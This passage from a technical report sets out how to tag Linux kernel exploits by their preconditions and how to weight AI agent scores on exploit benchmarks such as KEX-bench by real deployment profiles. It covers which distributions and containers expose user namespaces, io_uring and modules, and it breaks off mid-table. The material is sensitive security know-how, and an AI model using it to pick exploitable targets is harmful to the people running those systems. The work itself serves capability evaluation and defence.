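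In *SoK*, a survey of automated kernel exploitation, Kurmus, Mambretti and colleagues (2025) note that attackers use kernel bugs for denial of service as well as privilege escalation. This is another reason to tag the outcome, because a program that only crashes the machine may need fewer rights than one that takes control of it. If an evaluator copies the preconditions from a crash report to a full exploit, the exploit will seem to work on more systems than it does.

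### Which namespace the kernel checks

Each capability tag has to record the capability's name and whether the exploit needs it inside a user namespace or in the initial namespace, which covers the host. A notation such as "CAP_NET_ADMIN, namespace" and "CAP_NET_ADMIN, host" is enough.

A labeller can't tell from the subsystem alone whether an exploit needs CAP_NET_ADMIN in the initial namespace or in the namespace that owns the network. STAR Labs reproduces a permission check from traffic control, the net/sched code that became popular with kernelCTF entrants. The check calls netlink_capable, which looks for the capability in the initial namespace, and rejects every request except a read if the caller lacks it. Other traffic control operations call netlink_ns_capable, which accepts the capability in the namespace that owns the network. The names are so similar that a person labelling entries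 quickly could easily confuse them.

Some exploit write-ups give the necessary detail in a single phrase. Calif's *A Race Within A Race* describes a kernelCTF exploit for CVE-2025-38617, a bug in packet sockets, which let programs send and receive raw network packets. The attacker needs only CAP_NET_RAW, which the write-up describes as "obtainable through user namespaces". This identifies the capability and shows that the kernel accepts it when held in a user namespace. Without this detail, someone tagging the exploit would probably have recorded CAP_NET_ADMIN, the usual tag for a networking bug.

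Google's notebook lists CAP_SYS_ADMIN for both exploits of CVE-2022-0185, a bug in filesystem code. Entrants in Google's programme began without this capability on the host, so the bug must be in code that accepts it inside a user namespace. A reader might wrongly conclude that the exploits need host rights, because ordinary users can't mount a disk even inside a user namespace.

### Built in, loaded on demand or absent

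The exploit's record should include the kernel code the exploit needs and whether an ordinary user can make the kernel load it. If an ordinary user can't, a system with the module on disk is exposed only when an administrator or another program has already loaded it. The system's description should include whether the module is built in, available on disk or missing, because that varies between installations.

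A test run often doesn't show whether an exploit would work on a system that keeps the code it needs as a module, because the evaluator's kernel may have that code built in. Rerunning the exploit with the code as a separate, unloaded module tests this.

Copying build options literally from an advisory can wrongly exclude exposed systems. In a kernel configuration file, "=y" after an option means the feature is built into the kernel, and "=m" means it is available as a module. SSD Secure Disclosure's *Linux Kernel Pipapo Set Double Free LPE*, an advisory on an nftables bug, lists "CONFIG_NF_TABLES=y" as a requirement. A search for that exact text would miss distributions that ship nftables as a module, although users there may be able to reach the same code. The tag should be "nftables present" unless someone has shown that the built-in form matters.

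### Alternatives and options that must be off

A plain list of requirements implies that the exploit needs every item, which is often false. After the disclosure of CVE-2026-64564, a bug in SCTP, a network protocol used in telephone systems, a member of the oss-security list asked whether an attacker needed a private network namespace or any extra privileges. In *Re: CVE-2026-64564*, fourie (2026) replied that a separate network namespace is not strictly necessary. The exploit needs CAP_NET_RAW, which Docker grants to its containers by default, but not CAP_NET_ADMIN. An attacker with either capability can exploit the bug by at least one known method.

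If an evaluator recorded both capabilities as a list, a program would treat a container with only CAP_NET_RAW as safe, when fourie reports that the exploit escapes from exactly such a container. The record has to be a logical expression:

SCTP available AND (CAP_NET_RAW OR CAP_NET_ADMIN)

This expression covers the bug's known exploits together. The record for the exploit that fourie described would contain only CAP_NET_RAW. The evaluator has to score either the combined expression or the single-exploit record, and make the same choice for every entry, because an expression that covers several exploits will nearly always fit more systems.

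The nftables advisory from SSD Secure Disclosure lists three build options that must be on (the packet-filtering framework, nftables and user namespaces) and one that must be off, CONFIG_INIT_STACK_ALL_ZERO. This hardening option makes the kernel set certain temporary variables to zero before using them, and the bug depends on one that still contains old data. The researchers found the option off by default in AlmaLinux 9.5, a distribution advertised as compatible with Red Hat Enterprise Linux. If a record could list only what a system must have, it would omit this condition, and systems with the hardening would be wrongly counted as exposed.

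The advisory also seems to contradict itself, since it says that an unprivileged attacker can exploit the bug and that the attacker needs CAP_NET_ADMIN. The two statements fit together once user namespaces appear as a source of the capability rather than as a separate need:

packet filtering AND nftables AND NOT zeroed stack variables AND (CAP_NET_ADMIN already held OR permission to create user namespaces)

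Tagging an exploit only as "needs user namespaces" would miss cases where an attacker gets the required capability another way. On a server that forbids user namespaces, an ordinary account can't get the CAP_NET_ADMIN capability that the bug requires, but a network-management program may already hold it. An attacker who took over that program through a separate flaw would then have the capability too.

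### A first pass over KEX-bench

*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced KEX-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents try to gain particular kinds of control over a kernel, such as the ability to write to protected memory, without having to complete an attack. It has 25 tasks based on 20 Linux vulnerabilities, some of which are used in more than one task. An evaluator can get each bug's subsystem and type from the published table, but the table has no column for the rights needed to exploit it.

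Sorting the bugs by subsystem produces a first guess.

| Subsystem | CVEs | Tasks | First guess at the bug's needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| netfilter, including ipset | 8 | 12 | CAP_NET_ADMIN, namespace |
| Traffic control | 4 | 4 | CAP_NET_ADMIN, namespace |
| BPF | 4 | 4 | Permission for ordinary users to load BPF programs, or host rights |
| Filesystem core | 1 | 1 | CAP_SYS_ADMIN, namespace |
| SMB client | 1 | 1 | SMB client module, rights unknown |
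| Performance events | 1 | 1 | Access to performance monitoring, rights unknown |
| Other kernel code | 1 | 2 | Unknown |

The first two rows cover 12 of the 20 CVEs and 16 of the 25 tasks. If the guesses are right, an attacker with an ordinary account needs a user namespace for all of them. The filesystem bug, CVE-2022-0185 (discussed above), also needs one, which brings the count to 13 CVEs and 17 tasks. The three bugs with unknown rights could raise it to 16 CVEs and 21 tasks. So 68 to 84 per cent of the tasks probably depend on user namespaces, though this estimate is made before reading any write-ups and leaves out any BPF exploit that uses a namespace for another reason.

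These guesses need checking against write-ups, and the evidence varies in quality. For CVE-2023-4004, one of the netfilter bugs, the evidence is indirect. An SSD Secure Disclosure advisory describes a different bug as similar to CVE-2023-4004 but with one additional requirement, the missing hardening option. This implies that the two bugs share the other requirements, including CAP_NET_ADMIN.

Capability labels for traffic control bugs need caution, because Google's notebook gives CAP_SYS_ADMIN for CVE-2022-1055, an older bug in that subsystem that isn't on KEX-bench's list. The label may refer to creating the private network namespace, which itself requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN, and not to the vulnerable code. The choice of label doesn't matter on a system that lets users create user namespaces, because the user receives every capability at once. But a container that has CAP_NET_ADMIN and neither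 CAP_SYS_ADMIN nor permission to create namespaces would count as safe under a CAP_SYS_ADMIN label and exposed under a CAP_NET_ADMIN label.

The BPF entries require a separate check. BPF lets a program load small pieces of code into the kernel, for example to filter packets or trace events. The kernel normally checks for the relevant rights in the initial namespace, so an attacker can't obtain them by creating a user namespace. Some systems, however, let ordinary users load a few simple types of BPF program without special rights. A BPF bug may therefore be open to everyone on some machines and almost nobody on others, regardless of their rules on user namespaces.

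An unprivileged user could exploit at least three of the four BPF entries in KEX-bench on the test machine. Jang and colleagues ran every agent-submitted program as an unprivileged user. One combination of agent and model solved all six tasks that involve redirecting the kernel's execution, including one based on CVE-2024-41009, a BPF bug. Another solved eight of the nine tasks that involve leaking a kernel address. Three of those nine concern BPF bugs, so it solved at least two of the three.

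The most likely explanation is that the test kernels let ordinary users load BPF programs. The test account may also have held some additional right, which could be checked in the benchmark's configuration files. If the first explanation is correct, the tag for these entries is "BPF open to ordinary users OR the necessary right on the host". A system that forbids user namespaces but leaves BPF open would still expose these bugs, and one that allows user namespaces but restricts BPF would block them. Tagging all 20 bugs as "needs root-like rights" would misclassify both systems.

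### Checking the tags by removing features

Reading produces a draft of the record, which the evaluator tests by running the exploit with one permitted feature missing. The evaluator first runs the reference exploit several times on the original test machine to measure how often it succeeds. The evaluator then switches off one feature, such as io_uring, runs the exploit the same number of times, and restores the feature before going on to the next.

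ExploitGym already provides some of what is needed, with independent switches for KASLR and for the creation of user namespaces. It also keeps the flag on a raw disk device that a process cannot open if it is root only inside a user namespace. A weaker check might accept rights within a namespace as proof that the exploit had worked. An evaluator would need to add switches for io_uring and BPF, and for individual modules and capabilities.

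If an exploit still captures the flag after the evaluator removes io_uring, it doesn't need io_uring, and the evaluator can correct the tag even if the write-up lists it as a requirement. Failure after a removal is weaker evidence because it has several possible causes.

When an exploit fails after a removal, the simplest explanation is chance. Google requires 90 per cent reliability for its LTS reliability bonus and 70 per cent for any reward on the current mitigation target. If runs are independent, an exploit with 90 per cent reliability has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing three times in a row, so three failures after a removal are good evidence that the removal caused them. At 70 per cent reliability, the chance of three failures is 2.7 per cent, and it takes six to bring it below 0.1 per cent. An exploit that works only one time in five would fail ten times in a row by chance in about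 11 per cent of cases.

The removal may also have broken the exploit without closing off the bug. Many exploits contain addresses and structure sizes that are correct for only one exact kernel. Changing a build option means compiling a new kernel, in which these values may differ, and the exploit then fails even if the option has nothing to do with the bug. Settings that can be changed at boot or on a running system avoid most of this problem. If the option requires a new build, the evaluator can first update the values, which Google's style guide recommends collecting at the top of the exploit file. The evaluator can also run a program that only triggers the bug, since it depends less on the kernel's layout. Google lets entrants attach such a program to their reports.

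The trigger program also helps separate what the bug needs from what the exploit needs. If the trigger still works after the evaluator removes a feature but the full exploit doesn't, only the exploit needs that feature. If both fail, the bug probably needs it, although the trigger may have reached the vulnerable code by a route that needs the feature when another might not. Failed reruns can't prove that every route is closed, so the evaluator has to read the kernel source and confirm that each path to the vulnerable code passes through the same check. For widely used code, this can take longer than all the reruns together.

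Removing one feature at a time doesn't reveal when an exploit can use either of two features. Suppose an exploit tries CAP_NET_RAW first and falls back on CAP_NET_ADMIN. It succeeds when the evaluator removes either one, so both appear unnecessary, but it would fail if the evaluator removed both. Removing features in pairs solves this but requires more tests. Eight features have 28 pairs, compared with eight single removals, so it makes sense to test only pairs of features that could plausibly replace each other, such as two capabilities that apply to the same subsystem.

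People will still have to make many of the judgements, and they will sometimes disagree. Google's notebook has entries for three exploits of CVE-2022-27666. Two list CAP_NET_ADMIN as the capability the vulnerability requires, and the third lists CAP_NET_RAW. Either capability may be enough, or one of the labels may be wrong, and the notebook doesn't include enough information to tell.

A sensible precaution is to have two people label the same sample of entries independently. Suppose they label 40 entries for whether the bug needs a user namespace and agree on 34, or 85 per cent. If each answers "yes" for 70 per cent of the entries, they would agree on 58 per cent by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible: (0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.64. That would be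 tolerable for a first draft, but the six disputed entries are 15 per cent of the sample, enough to move a weighted score noticeably, so the evaluator should rerun them first.

Some tags will still be uncertain after the reruns and the reading. The record should mark them "unknown", and the evaluator can calculate any later score twice, once assuming every unknown precondition applies and once assuming none do. If the two scores differ widely, the corpus needs more labelling before anyone relies on the result.

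## What real Linux systems let an ordinary user reach

An exploit's tags are useful only alongside corresponding facts about the systems people run. A deployment profile records those facts for one class of system, such as an ordinary login on Debian 13 or a default Docker container on an Ubuntu host. It lists the settings, modules and starting rights under the same fields as the exploit's record, so a program can compare the two. The profile also needs a version and a date, because a routine update can change anything it lists.

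An evaluator can fill in a profile from the vendor's documentation, from the settings on an installed machine, or by trying an operation there and recording how the kernel responds. Documentation is the easiest source to use, but it often omits the setting that matters. Ubuntu's security overview for version 26.04 covers disk encryption, web-server defaults, container tool versions and the kernel version (7.0), but it doesn't give the defaults for user namespaces or io_uring. The best public evidence on user namespaces comes from a researcher who tried one exploit on many systems.

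### One bug on 16 distributions

The bug is the Open vSwitch flaw from the earlier Fedora example, and it lets an ordinary user become root. The researcher manizada (2026), in *OVSwrap (CVE-2026-64531)*, reported it to the kernel's developers on 19 June and published it on 28 July, with results for 16 distributions in several dozen releases and editions. In the notation used for exploit records, its preconditions are:

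Open vSwitch AND connection tracking with FTP support AND (permission to create user and network namespaces OR CAP_NET_ADMIN, namespace)

The kernel must also contain a change from March 2025 that exposed the flaw, and it must lack the later fix.

The full results have 28 rows, some of which cover several releases. The exploit worked on the default system in 18 rows, though two of these required an ordinary kernel update first. The 18 include Debian 12 and 13, Ubuntu 22.04 and 24.04, Amazon Linux 2023, Arch Linux, Fedora 40 to 44, four AlmaLinux releases, and some editions of Rocky Linux and CentOS Stream. They are labelled "stock-default exploitable", which means that the system has an affected kernel, contains the necessary modules and permits unprivileged namespaces by default. Each row therefore also records those defaults, which makes the test more useful for building profiles than an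 ordinary list of affected products.

Four rows needed a change to the default system before the exploit worked:

- Ubuntu 26.04's AppArmor policy blocked unprivileged user namespaces on the desktop, on the server and in the kernels built for cloud services.
- Arch's optional linux-hardened kernel blocked them with a kernel setting.
- Oracle Linux 8, 9 and 10 images had no files for the Open vSwitch and connection-tracking modules. The exploit worked after the researcher installed and loaded them.
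- Linux Mint 21.3 came with a kernel that lacked the March 2025 change, but an optional newer kernel for the same release had it.

The March 2025 change was absent from all the kernels tested in the last six rows: Amazon Linux 2, Debian 11, Rocky Linux 8, Ubuntu 18.04, Ubuntu 20.04 and openSUSE Leap 16.0.

The systems in ten rows resisted the exploit as shipped. In seven of them, including Linux Mint 21.3, the kernel did not have the exploitable bug. A namespace restriction or a missing module protected the other three. This difference matters when an evaluator considers another bug. Ubuntu 18.04's old kernel offers no protection against an older, unpatched flaw, whereas Ubuntu 26.04's policy should obstruct most exploits that get CAP_NET_ADMIN from a user namespace. If the evaluator recorded both systems as "not exploitable" and applied that result to the rest of a corpus, the score for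 Ubuntu 18.04 could be badly wrong.

Ubuntu 24.04 is harder to classify because it restricts unprivileged user namespaces, but the exploit still worked there through a gap in the restriction. A profile based only on Ubuntu's documentation would have recorded the feature as restricted and the system as safe from this exploit. The right entry also depends on the attacker. A published exploit that creates its namespace in the usual way would probably fail, but someone who knew about the gap might adapt it. An evaluator can score the release under both assumptions, as with an exploit whose tag is unknown.

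### Why a distribution's name is too coarse

Seven of the 16 distributions appear in more than one of the three groups, and Ubuntu appears in all three. A profile labelled only "Ubuntu" could therefore overstate or understate what an ordinary user can reach.

Official advice is often this coarse. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* described the affected systems as Debian 12 and later, Red Hat variants, and Ubuntu since 22.04. That list is a sensible guide to what needs attention, since the Ubuntu 26.04 kernels in the test contained the bug even though a policy blocked the exploit. But it is too broad as a description of exposure. It includes Ubuntu 26.04 as shipped, and it also seems to include Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL) 9.6, whose kernel doesn't contain the commits that introduced the flaw, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-64531*. The RHEL-compatible AlmaLinux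 9.7 was exploitable by default, so even "version 9 of the Red Hat family" covers both exposed and unexposed systems.

Kernel version numbers are more precise but can still mislead. The main 6.12 series got the March 2025 change in 6.12.20. openSUSE Leap 16.0 also has a 6.12 kernel, but SUSE maintains its own version, and the tested build lacked the change. Fedora 40, like Fedora 41, became exploitable only after an ordinary update.

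Editions of the same release can differ too. The results cover only the desktop editions of Rocky Linux 9 and 10, so they are weak evidence about a Rocky server, which may have a different set of modules. A usable profile therefore specifies the exact kernel build and the edition.

The University of Wisconsin–Madison also warned that the Open vSwitch module doesn't have to be active for a system to be vulnerable. A list of loaded modules would therefore miss exposed machines that have the module only on disk.

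Only the namespace results apply to other exploits, since a distribution can ship Open vSwitch and leave out rxrpc or SCTP. The test also doesn't show whether systems whose kernels lacked the bug, such as Debian 11 and Amazon Linux 2, permit unprivileged user namespaces.

### Where distributors and Google limit io_uring

RHEL 10 includes io_uring but turns it off by default. Red Hat's *Chapter 7. Technology Preview features*, from the 10.2 release notes, classes it as a preview that administrators can enable for all users or only for root. Red Hat's *mark io_uring tech preview*, the ticket for this decision, gives the kernel build as 6.12.0-31.el10, which is specific enough to use in a profile.

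Red Hat was initially stricter in RHEL 9. Its ticket for version 9.0, *Disable io_uring*, led to a change that left io_uring out of the kernel build by default. Moyer writes in *RHEL* that Red Hat did this because io_uring was still under very active development, and that it planned to reassess the decision at every minor release. A profile based on version 9.0 may therefore be wrong for later releases of RHEL 9.

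An exploit that needs io_uring fails on a default system whether the kernel was built without io_uring or has it turned off. But an administrator who wants io_uring on a kernel built without it needs a different kernel, while on RHEL 10 someone who wants a faster database can enable it with one command. A larger share of installed RHEL 10 machines may therefore differ from the default.

Google also decided to limit io_uring in its products after the 2023 review described earlier. It acknowledged that security problems in io_uring received prompt and comprehensive fixes, but considered the code too new and too useful to attackers to be safe for anything except trusted components. The decision presumably affected Android and ChromeOS, but 2026 builds may have different settings. The kernelCTF rules list io_uring as enabled on COS, so the decision did not remove it from every Google product.

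Debian, Ubuntu and Amazon Linux presumably keep the kernel's own permissive default. A distributor can change it, so the evaluator should check the setting on an installed machine before recording it.

### Testing containers with probes

Container software can filter a program's system calls and remove its Linux capabilities. An evaluator can run probes inside the container to find out how much of the host's kernel the program can still reach. A probe is a small program that attempts one operation and records whether the kernel refuses it at entry or runs code in the relevant subsystem.

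Edera's *Sysbox Increases Kernel Attack Surface By 267 Percent* reports the results of 40 such probes. They test operations such as creating namespaces, mounting filesystems, adding network devices, changing firewall rules and loading BPF programs. Edera sells a product that gives each workload its own kernel, so it has a commercial interest in showing that shared kernels are risky. It has published the probe tool and raw output, so others can check the counts.

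Edera classifies an operation as refused if the kernel returns EPERM or EACCES, the error codes for denied permission. It counts any other result as reached. For example, EINVAL means "invalid argument", and Edera reasons that the kernel must have run some of the subsystem's code to find the argument invalid. The operation doesn't have to succeed, because an attacker only needs the code to run.

Edera ran the comparison on one machine with Ubuntu 24.04 and kernel 6.17. A default Docker container reached 9 of the 40 operations. A container under Sysbox, which lets people run Docker inside a container by giving every container a user namespace, reached 33. Edera names seven operations that Sysbox blocked but a privileged container could reach, so the privileged container apparently reached all 40.

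Docker's default seccomp profile explains much of the gap between 9 and 33. It stops a process from creating a user namespace unless the process holds CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which a default container lacks. In Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, a pod (the basic unit for running containers) reached 13 operations with no security settings and 9 with the RuntimeDefault setting, which applies the container software's own seccomp profile. "Container" is therefore also too coarse a label, because the same image can have different access to the kernel depending on how an operator starts it.

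The 267 per cent in Edera's title is the increase from 9 to 33 operations. It gives each probe the same weight, although some subsystems contain far more known bugs than others. In Edera's earlier survey of kernel vulnerabilities exposed by user namespaces, nearly half were in nftables. An evaluator scoring a corpus should use the individual probe results and ignore the total. If most exploits in the corpus attack nftables, the nftables probe matters more than the rest combined.

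### Where the probe's rule can go wrong

Edera's rule can count a disabled feature as reachable. Administrators can turn off user namespaces by setting the maximum number to zero. An attempt to create one then fails with ENOSPC, which normally means that space has run out. Since this is neither EPERM nor EACCES, the published rule would count the operation as reached. The same problem can arise when the kernel lacks code for a requested protocol and returns an error for an unsupported type. A seccomp filter can also cause it, because the filter's author chooses which error a blocked call returns.

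Edera's rule can also produce the opposite error. The kernel checks that a BPF program is safe before accepting it, and it can return EACCES if the program fails. Under the rule, this result would count as a refusal, even though the attacker had already reached the checking code, which has contained exploitable bugs.

A third problem is that some security policies let a user create a user namespace but withhold the Linux capabilities that would normally come with it. A probe that only creates the namespace would succeed even though an exploit that needs CAP_NET_ADMIN inside it would fail. The evaluator needs a second probe that creates the namespace and then tries an operation requiring that capability.

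These errors are unlikely to explain the difference between Docker's 9 and Sysbox's 33. They matter more in a profile, where one wrong cell could change the result for a dozen exploits. If the evaluator records the exact error code for each probe, someone else can check the classification. The evaluator can also run the probe as root on the same kernel, to see what it returns when access is open, and then on a kernel known to lack the feature. If the result is still unclear, the kernel's tracing tools can show whether a given function ran.

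Even a correct probe result covers only the operation the probe tested. A probe that adds an nftables chain shows that nftables is reachable, but an exploit may need an nftables feature that the system lacks. For important entries, a program that triggers the bug itself is a better test than a general probe.

The host's settings also affect the counts. Edera used the same machine throughout to make the comparison fair, but that machine had Ubuntu 24.04's namespace restriction. A Kubernetes pod without a seccomp profile might reach more than 13 operations on a Debian host, where the default policy is more permissive. A profile of what a system exposes should therefore describe both the host and the container.

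### When the attacker reaches a different kernel

Edera ran the same tool inside its own product and found all 40 operations reachable. The workload there runs as root in a kernel that no other customer uses, so damage to that kernel doesn't directly affect other customers. A profile has to identify which kernel the attacker can reach. Otherwise Edera's product would look as exposed as a privileged container, even though an attacker who took over the workload's kernel would still have to break out of it to harm anyone else.

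gVisor, an open-source sandbox for containers, also puts another kernel between the program and the host. It handles the program's system calls in a kernel that itself runs as an ordinary program, so far fewer requests reach the host's Linux kernel. Adding up the yearly figures in gVisor's own security record gives 109 vulnerabilities from 2016 to 2026, of which the project counts 105 as "defended". Of the other four, three required patches and one, a processor flaw, required a fix outside gVisor.

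That record includes many bugs in nftables, traffic control and io_uring, which kernelCTF entrants have often attacked, so it is encouraging for a kernelCTF corpus. But the project both chose the entries and judged the outcomes itself. The entries are high-impact vulnerabilities from security bulletins for Google's Kubernetes service, and some are not kernel bugs, such as flaws in curl and in container software. The 96 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how many kernel exploits gVisor would stop. An evaluator could reasonably start by assuming that most of the corpus can't reach the host's kernel from inside gVisor, then run trigger programs to check.

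### A profile that changes from build to build

Google Cloud's *Container-Optimized OS Release Notes* (2026) provide unusually detailed evidence about COS because they list changes for each build. In October 2026, the maximum number of user namespaces on milestone 129, a release line with kernel 6.12, moved between 31,591 and 31,589. It stayed at half the maximum number of threads, which is the kernel's default. This suggests that Google has not disabled user namespaces through this limit, but a seccomp profile or another policy may still stop a process in a container from creating one.

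The notes also list fixes with labels such as KCTF-71e99ee, apparently for bugs that came to Google through kernelCTF. At least 15 of these labels appear for milestone 129 between late February and late August 2026. An evaluator can use them to work out which bugs in the corpus a given build still contains. Searching only for CVE numbers, the usual identifiers for vulnerabilities, would miss these fixes.

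Older release lines don't always receive fixes on the same day as newer ones. Google Cloud included the fix labelled 71e99ee in milestone 129 on 17 March and in milestone 121, which has kernel 6.6, on 23 March. Another fix, 42156f9, reached milestone 121 three days before milestone 129. Three labels from the newer line don't appear in the older line's notes up to 1 May. The older kernel may never have had those bugs, or it may still have been waiting for the fixes, so the missing labels don't show whether the system was exposed.

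Google also adds kernel code between builds. On 3 February 2026 it enabled a traffic-control module called TC Traffic Police in milestone 121. An attacker couldn't have reached a bug in that module on the previous build. In milestone 129 it enabled the kernel feature UDMABUF for x86-64 machines on 17 August, and added support for loading the CephFS filesystem driver on 21 September. Variants of the same release can have different settings too. In May, Google applied extra hardening only to variants labelled "cchost". An accurate profile would therefore have to specify the build and variant, not just "COS 129".

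### The profiles in one table

The table gives defaults for an attacker who starts in the stated account or container. "Open" means ordinary users can create user namespaces and use them for this kind of exploit. "None" under Linux capabilities refers to rights on the host, not inside a namespace. An evaluator would have to check each "unknown" cell on the exact build in use.

| Profile | Version or date | User namespaces | io_uring | Starting Linux capabilities | Modules |
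|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu 22.04, login | July 2026 | Open | Unknown | None | Open vSwitch available |
| Ubuntu 24.04, login | July 2026 | Restricted, with a gap | Unknown | None | Open vSwitch available |
| Ubuntu 26.04, login | Kernel 7.0, July 2026 | Closed | Unknown | None | Open vSwitch available |
| Debian 12 and 13, login | July 2026 | Open | Unknown | None | Open vSwitch available |
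| Amazon Linux 2023, login | Kernels 6.1, 6.12 and 6.18, July 2026 | Open | Unknown | None | Open vSwitch available |
| AlmaLinux 10.2, login | July 2026 | Open | Unknown, but off in RHEL 10 | None | Open vSwitch available |
| RHEL 10, login | Version 10.2 | Unknown, but open in AlmaLinux 10.2 | Off | None | rxrpc absent in 10.1 |
| RHEL 9, login | Several releases | Unknown | Absent in 9.0, unknown later | None | Unknown |
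| Oracle Linux 8, 9 and 10, login on KVM image | July 2026 | Open | Unknown | None | Open vSwitch absent |
| Docker container, default seccomp | Ubuntu 24.04 host, kernel 6.17 | Closed | Unknown | CAP_NET_RAW, but not CAP_SYS_ADMIN; others unknown | Same as host |
| Kubernetes pod, RuntimeDefault seccomp | Ubuntu 24.04 host, kernel 6.17 | Probably closed | Unknown | Unknown | Same as host |
| Kubernetes pod, no seccomp profile | Ubuntu 24.04 host, kernel 6.17 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Same as host |
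| COS 129, container | Kernel 6.12, October 2026 | Limit above zero, other policy unknown | In the kernel, switch unknown | Depends on container settings | Changes between builds |
| Android, ordinary app | 2026 | Unknown | Unknown, Google policy to limit it | Unknown | Unknown |
| ChromeOS, ordinary user | 2026 | Unknown | Unknown, Google policy to limit it | Unknown | Unknown |
| gVisor sandbox | 2026 | Separate kernel, host access unknown | Separate kernel, host access unknown | Unknown | Host modules mostly out of reach |

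The namespace column is usable for several common distributions, mainly because of one researcher's work on one bug. The io_uring column is almost empty, which would be a serious problem for a corpus from the period when most submissions to Google exploited io_uring. Much of the missing data would be easy to collect, since reading the switch on an installed machine takes seconds.

Some entries are inferred from the OVSwrap results. For instance, the exploit needed only the missing modules to work on the Oracle Linux images, which implies that their default settings already permitted user namespaces. In the table, AlmaLinux's settings don't count as proof of RHEL's, because compatible distributions can have different defaults.

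### How many systems match each profile

As of October 2026, there appears to be no representative public census of these settings on Linux systems in use. Such a census would have to record the kernel build, the namespace policy, the io_uring switch, the available modules and the rights attackers are likely to start with. A survey of distribution names would be easier to run, but the OVSwrap results show how much it would leave out. Even a perfect count of Ubuntu servers wouldn't show how many ran 24.04 rather than 26.04, or how many administrators had changed the namespace policy.

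In the OVSwrap results, 18 of 28 rows (64 per cent) are exploitable. That percentage doesn't measure the share of Linux users who are exposed, because the researcher didn't choose the rows according to how many people use each system. The row for Gentoo, which has a fairly specialised following, counts the same as the row for Debian 12 and 13. Splitting Debian into two rows would raise the percentage without changing anybody's exposure.

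Real systems can expose more or less than their defaults. An administrator may enable io_uring on RHEL 10 for one application or disable user namespaces across a fleet of Debian servers. Security advice can also lead many administrators to change settings at once. For OVSwrap, manizada's suggestions included blocking the Open vSwitch module and disabling unprivileged user namespaces until a fix was in place. Some administrators will have left those restrictions on after patching, so data collected before July 2026 could overstate exposure that autumn, even for bugs unrelated to Open vSwitch.

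Container settings present the same difficulty. Edera reports that many Kubernetes operators don't apply the available seccomp profile, but it gives no count. Its probes can be used to compare pods with and without the profile, but not to determine how common each kind is.

An evaluator also has to decide which systems to count before looking for shares. Android phones almost certainly outnumber Linux servers by a wide margin, so they would dominate an estimate for "all Linux systems", and almost every cell in Android's profile is unknown. A bank assessing its own servers would leave phones out. The choice of unit can matter just as much. If a company has ten ordinary servers with one exposed account each and one Kubernetes machine that runs 50 pods, the Kubernetes machine is 9 per cent of the machines, but its pods are 83 per cent of the places where an attacker might start. Counting machines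 suits an estimate of how many hosts could be compromised, while counting accounts and pods suits an estimate of how often a foothold would be useful.

A single organisation can measure its own systems directly by choosing machines at random from its inventory, reading the relevant settings and running probes from the accounts and containers that attackers are most likely to compromise. If half of a random sample of 400 machines from a large fleet permitted unprivileged user namespaces, the estimate for the fleet would have a margin of error of about five percentage points at the 95 per cent confidence level. A sample that included only machines with up-to-date inventory software could be much further off, because it would tend to miss neglected machines, which are the most likely to lack patches and newer restrictions.

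Cloud providers and distributors may have better data on the systems they manage, but their customers are not a random sample of Linux users either. Until someone publishes a broader survey, evaluators making claims about Linux systems in general will have to assume the shares, state those assumptions, and show how the result changes under other plausible values.

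## Calculating a deployment-weighted score

After a program matches the exploit records to the deployment profiles, the evaluator combines those matches with the model's test results and each profile's share of systems. The arithmetic is simple, but choosing the denominator and judging what conclusions a few dozen entries can support are harder.

### Four measures

Let N be the number of entries in the corpus. For entry i and profile d, r(i,d) is 1 if the profile satisfies all the entry's tags and 0 otherwise. The success score s(i) is 1 if the model solved entry i in the test environment and 0 otherwise. The deployment weight w(d) is the share of the systems of interest that profile d represents, and the weights add up to 1.

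R(d) is the number of entries reachable on profile d, which is the sum of r(i,d) over all entries. K(d) is the number of those entries that are solved, which is the sum of r(i,d) × s(i) over all entries.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw success rate | Sum of s(i) over all entries, divided by N | How much of the corpus can the model exploit in the test environment? |
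| Reachable yield | Sum over profiles of w(d) × K(d) / N | Averaged over real systems, how much of the corpus can the model exploit and also reach? |
| Success among reachable entries | K(d) / R(d) on one profile, or the sum of w(d) × K(d) / R(d) over all profiles | Where a system exposes a bug, how often does the model exploit it? |
| Coverage | Sum of w(d) over the profiles where K(d) is at least 1 | On what share of systems could at least one of the model's exploits run? |

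Reachable yield can't exceed the raw rate, because r(i,d) can only remove successes. The weighting therefore corrects for access that the test machine allows but real systems don't. It can't account for risk from kernel code that real systems load but the corpus doesn't test.

The yield is a form of post-stratification, a method from survey statistics. A pollster whose sample contains too many older people can average the answers within each age group, then weight each average by the group's known share of the population. Gelman (2007), in *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling*, writes the estimate as the sum of each group's population size times its estimated average, divided by the total population. Here the profiles are the groups, w(d) is the population share, and K(d)/N is the group's average. Unlike a poll respondent, who belongs to only one group, a solved exploit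 can count on several profiles, so one lucky success can raise the results for all of those profiles at once.

Researchers have proposed similar weightings for AI benchmarks in general. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares a model's knowledge to a bridge whose supports are two metres apart in some places and eight in others. The average gap is five metres, but the eight-metre gaps make up 80 per cent of the crossing. A benchmark average can mislead users in the same way, so Gans favours evaluations weighted by use. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for "deployment-weighted scores", although its experiments test a different part of the method.

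### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A corpus has 20 entries, and the model solves 10 of them. The three deployment profiles have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

| What the entries need | Entries | Solved | Everything allowed (0.4) | User namespaces blocked (0.3) | User namespaces and io_uring blocked (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User namespaces | 12 | 6 | Reachable | No | No |
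| io_uring | 3 | 2 | Reachable | Reachable | No |
| User namespaces and a module | 2 | 1 | Reachable | No | No |
| Nothing special | 3 | 1 | Reachable | Reachable | Reachable |

Adding up the columns gives the counts for each profile.

| Profile | Reachable, R(d) | Reachable and solved, K(d) | K(d) / N | K(d) / R(d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything allowed | 20 | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| User namespaces blocked | 6 | 3 | 15% | 50% |
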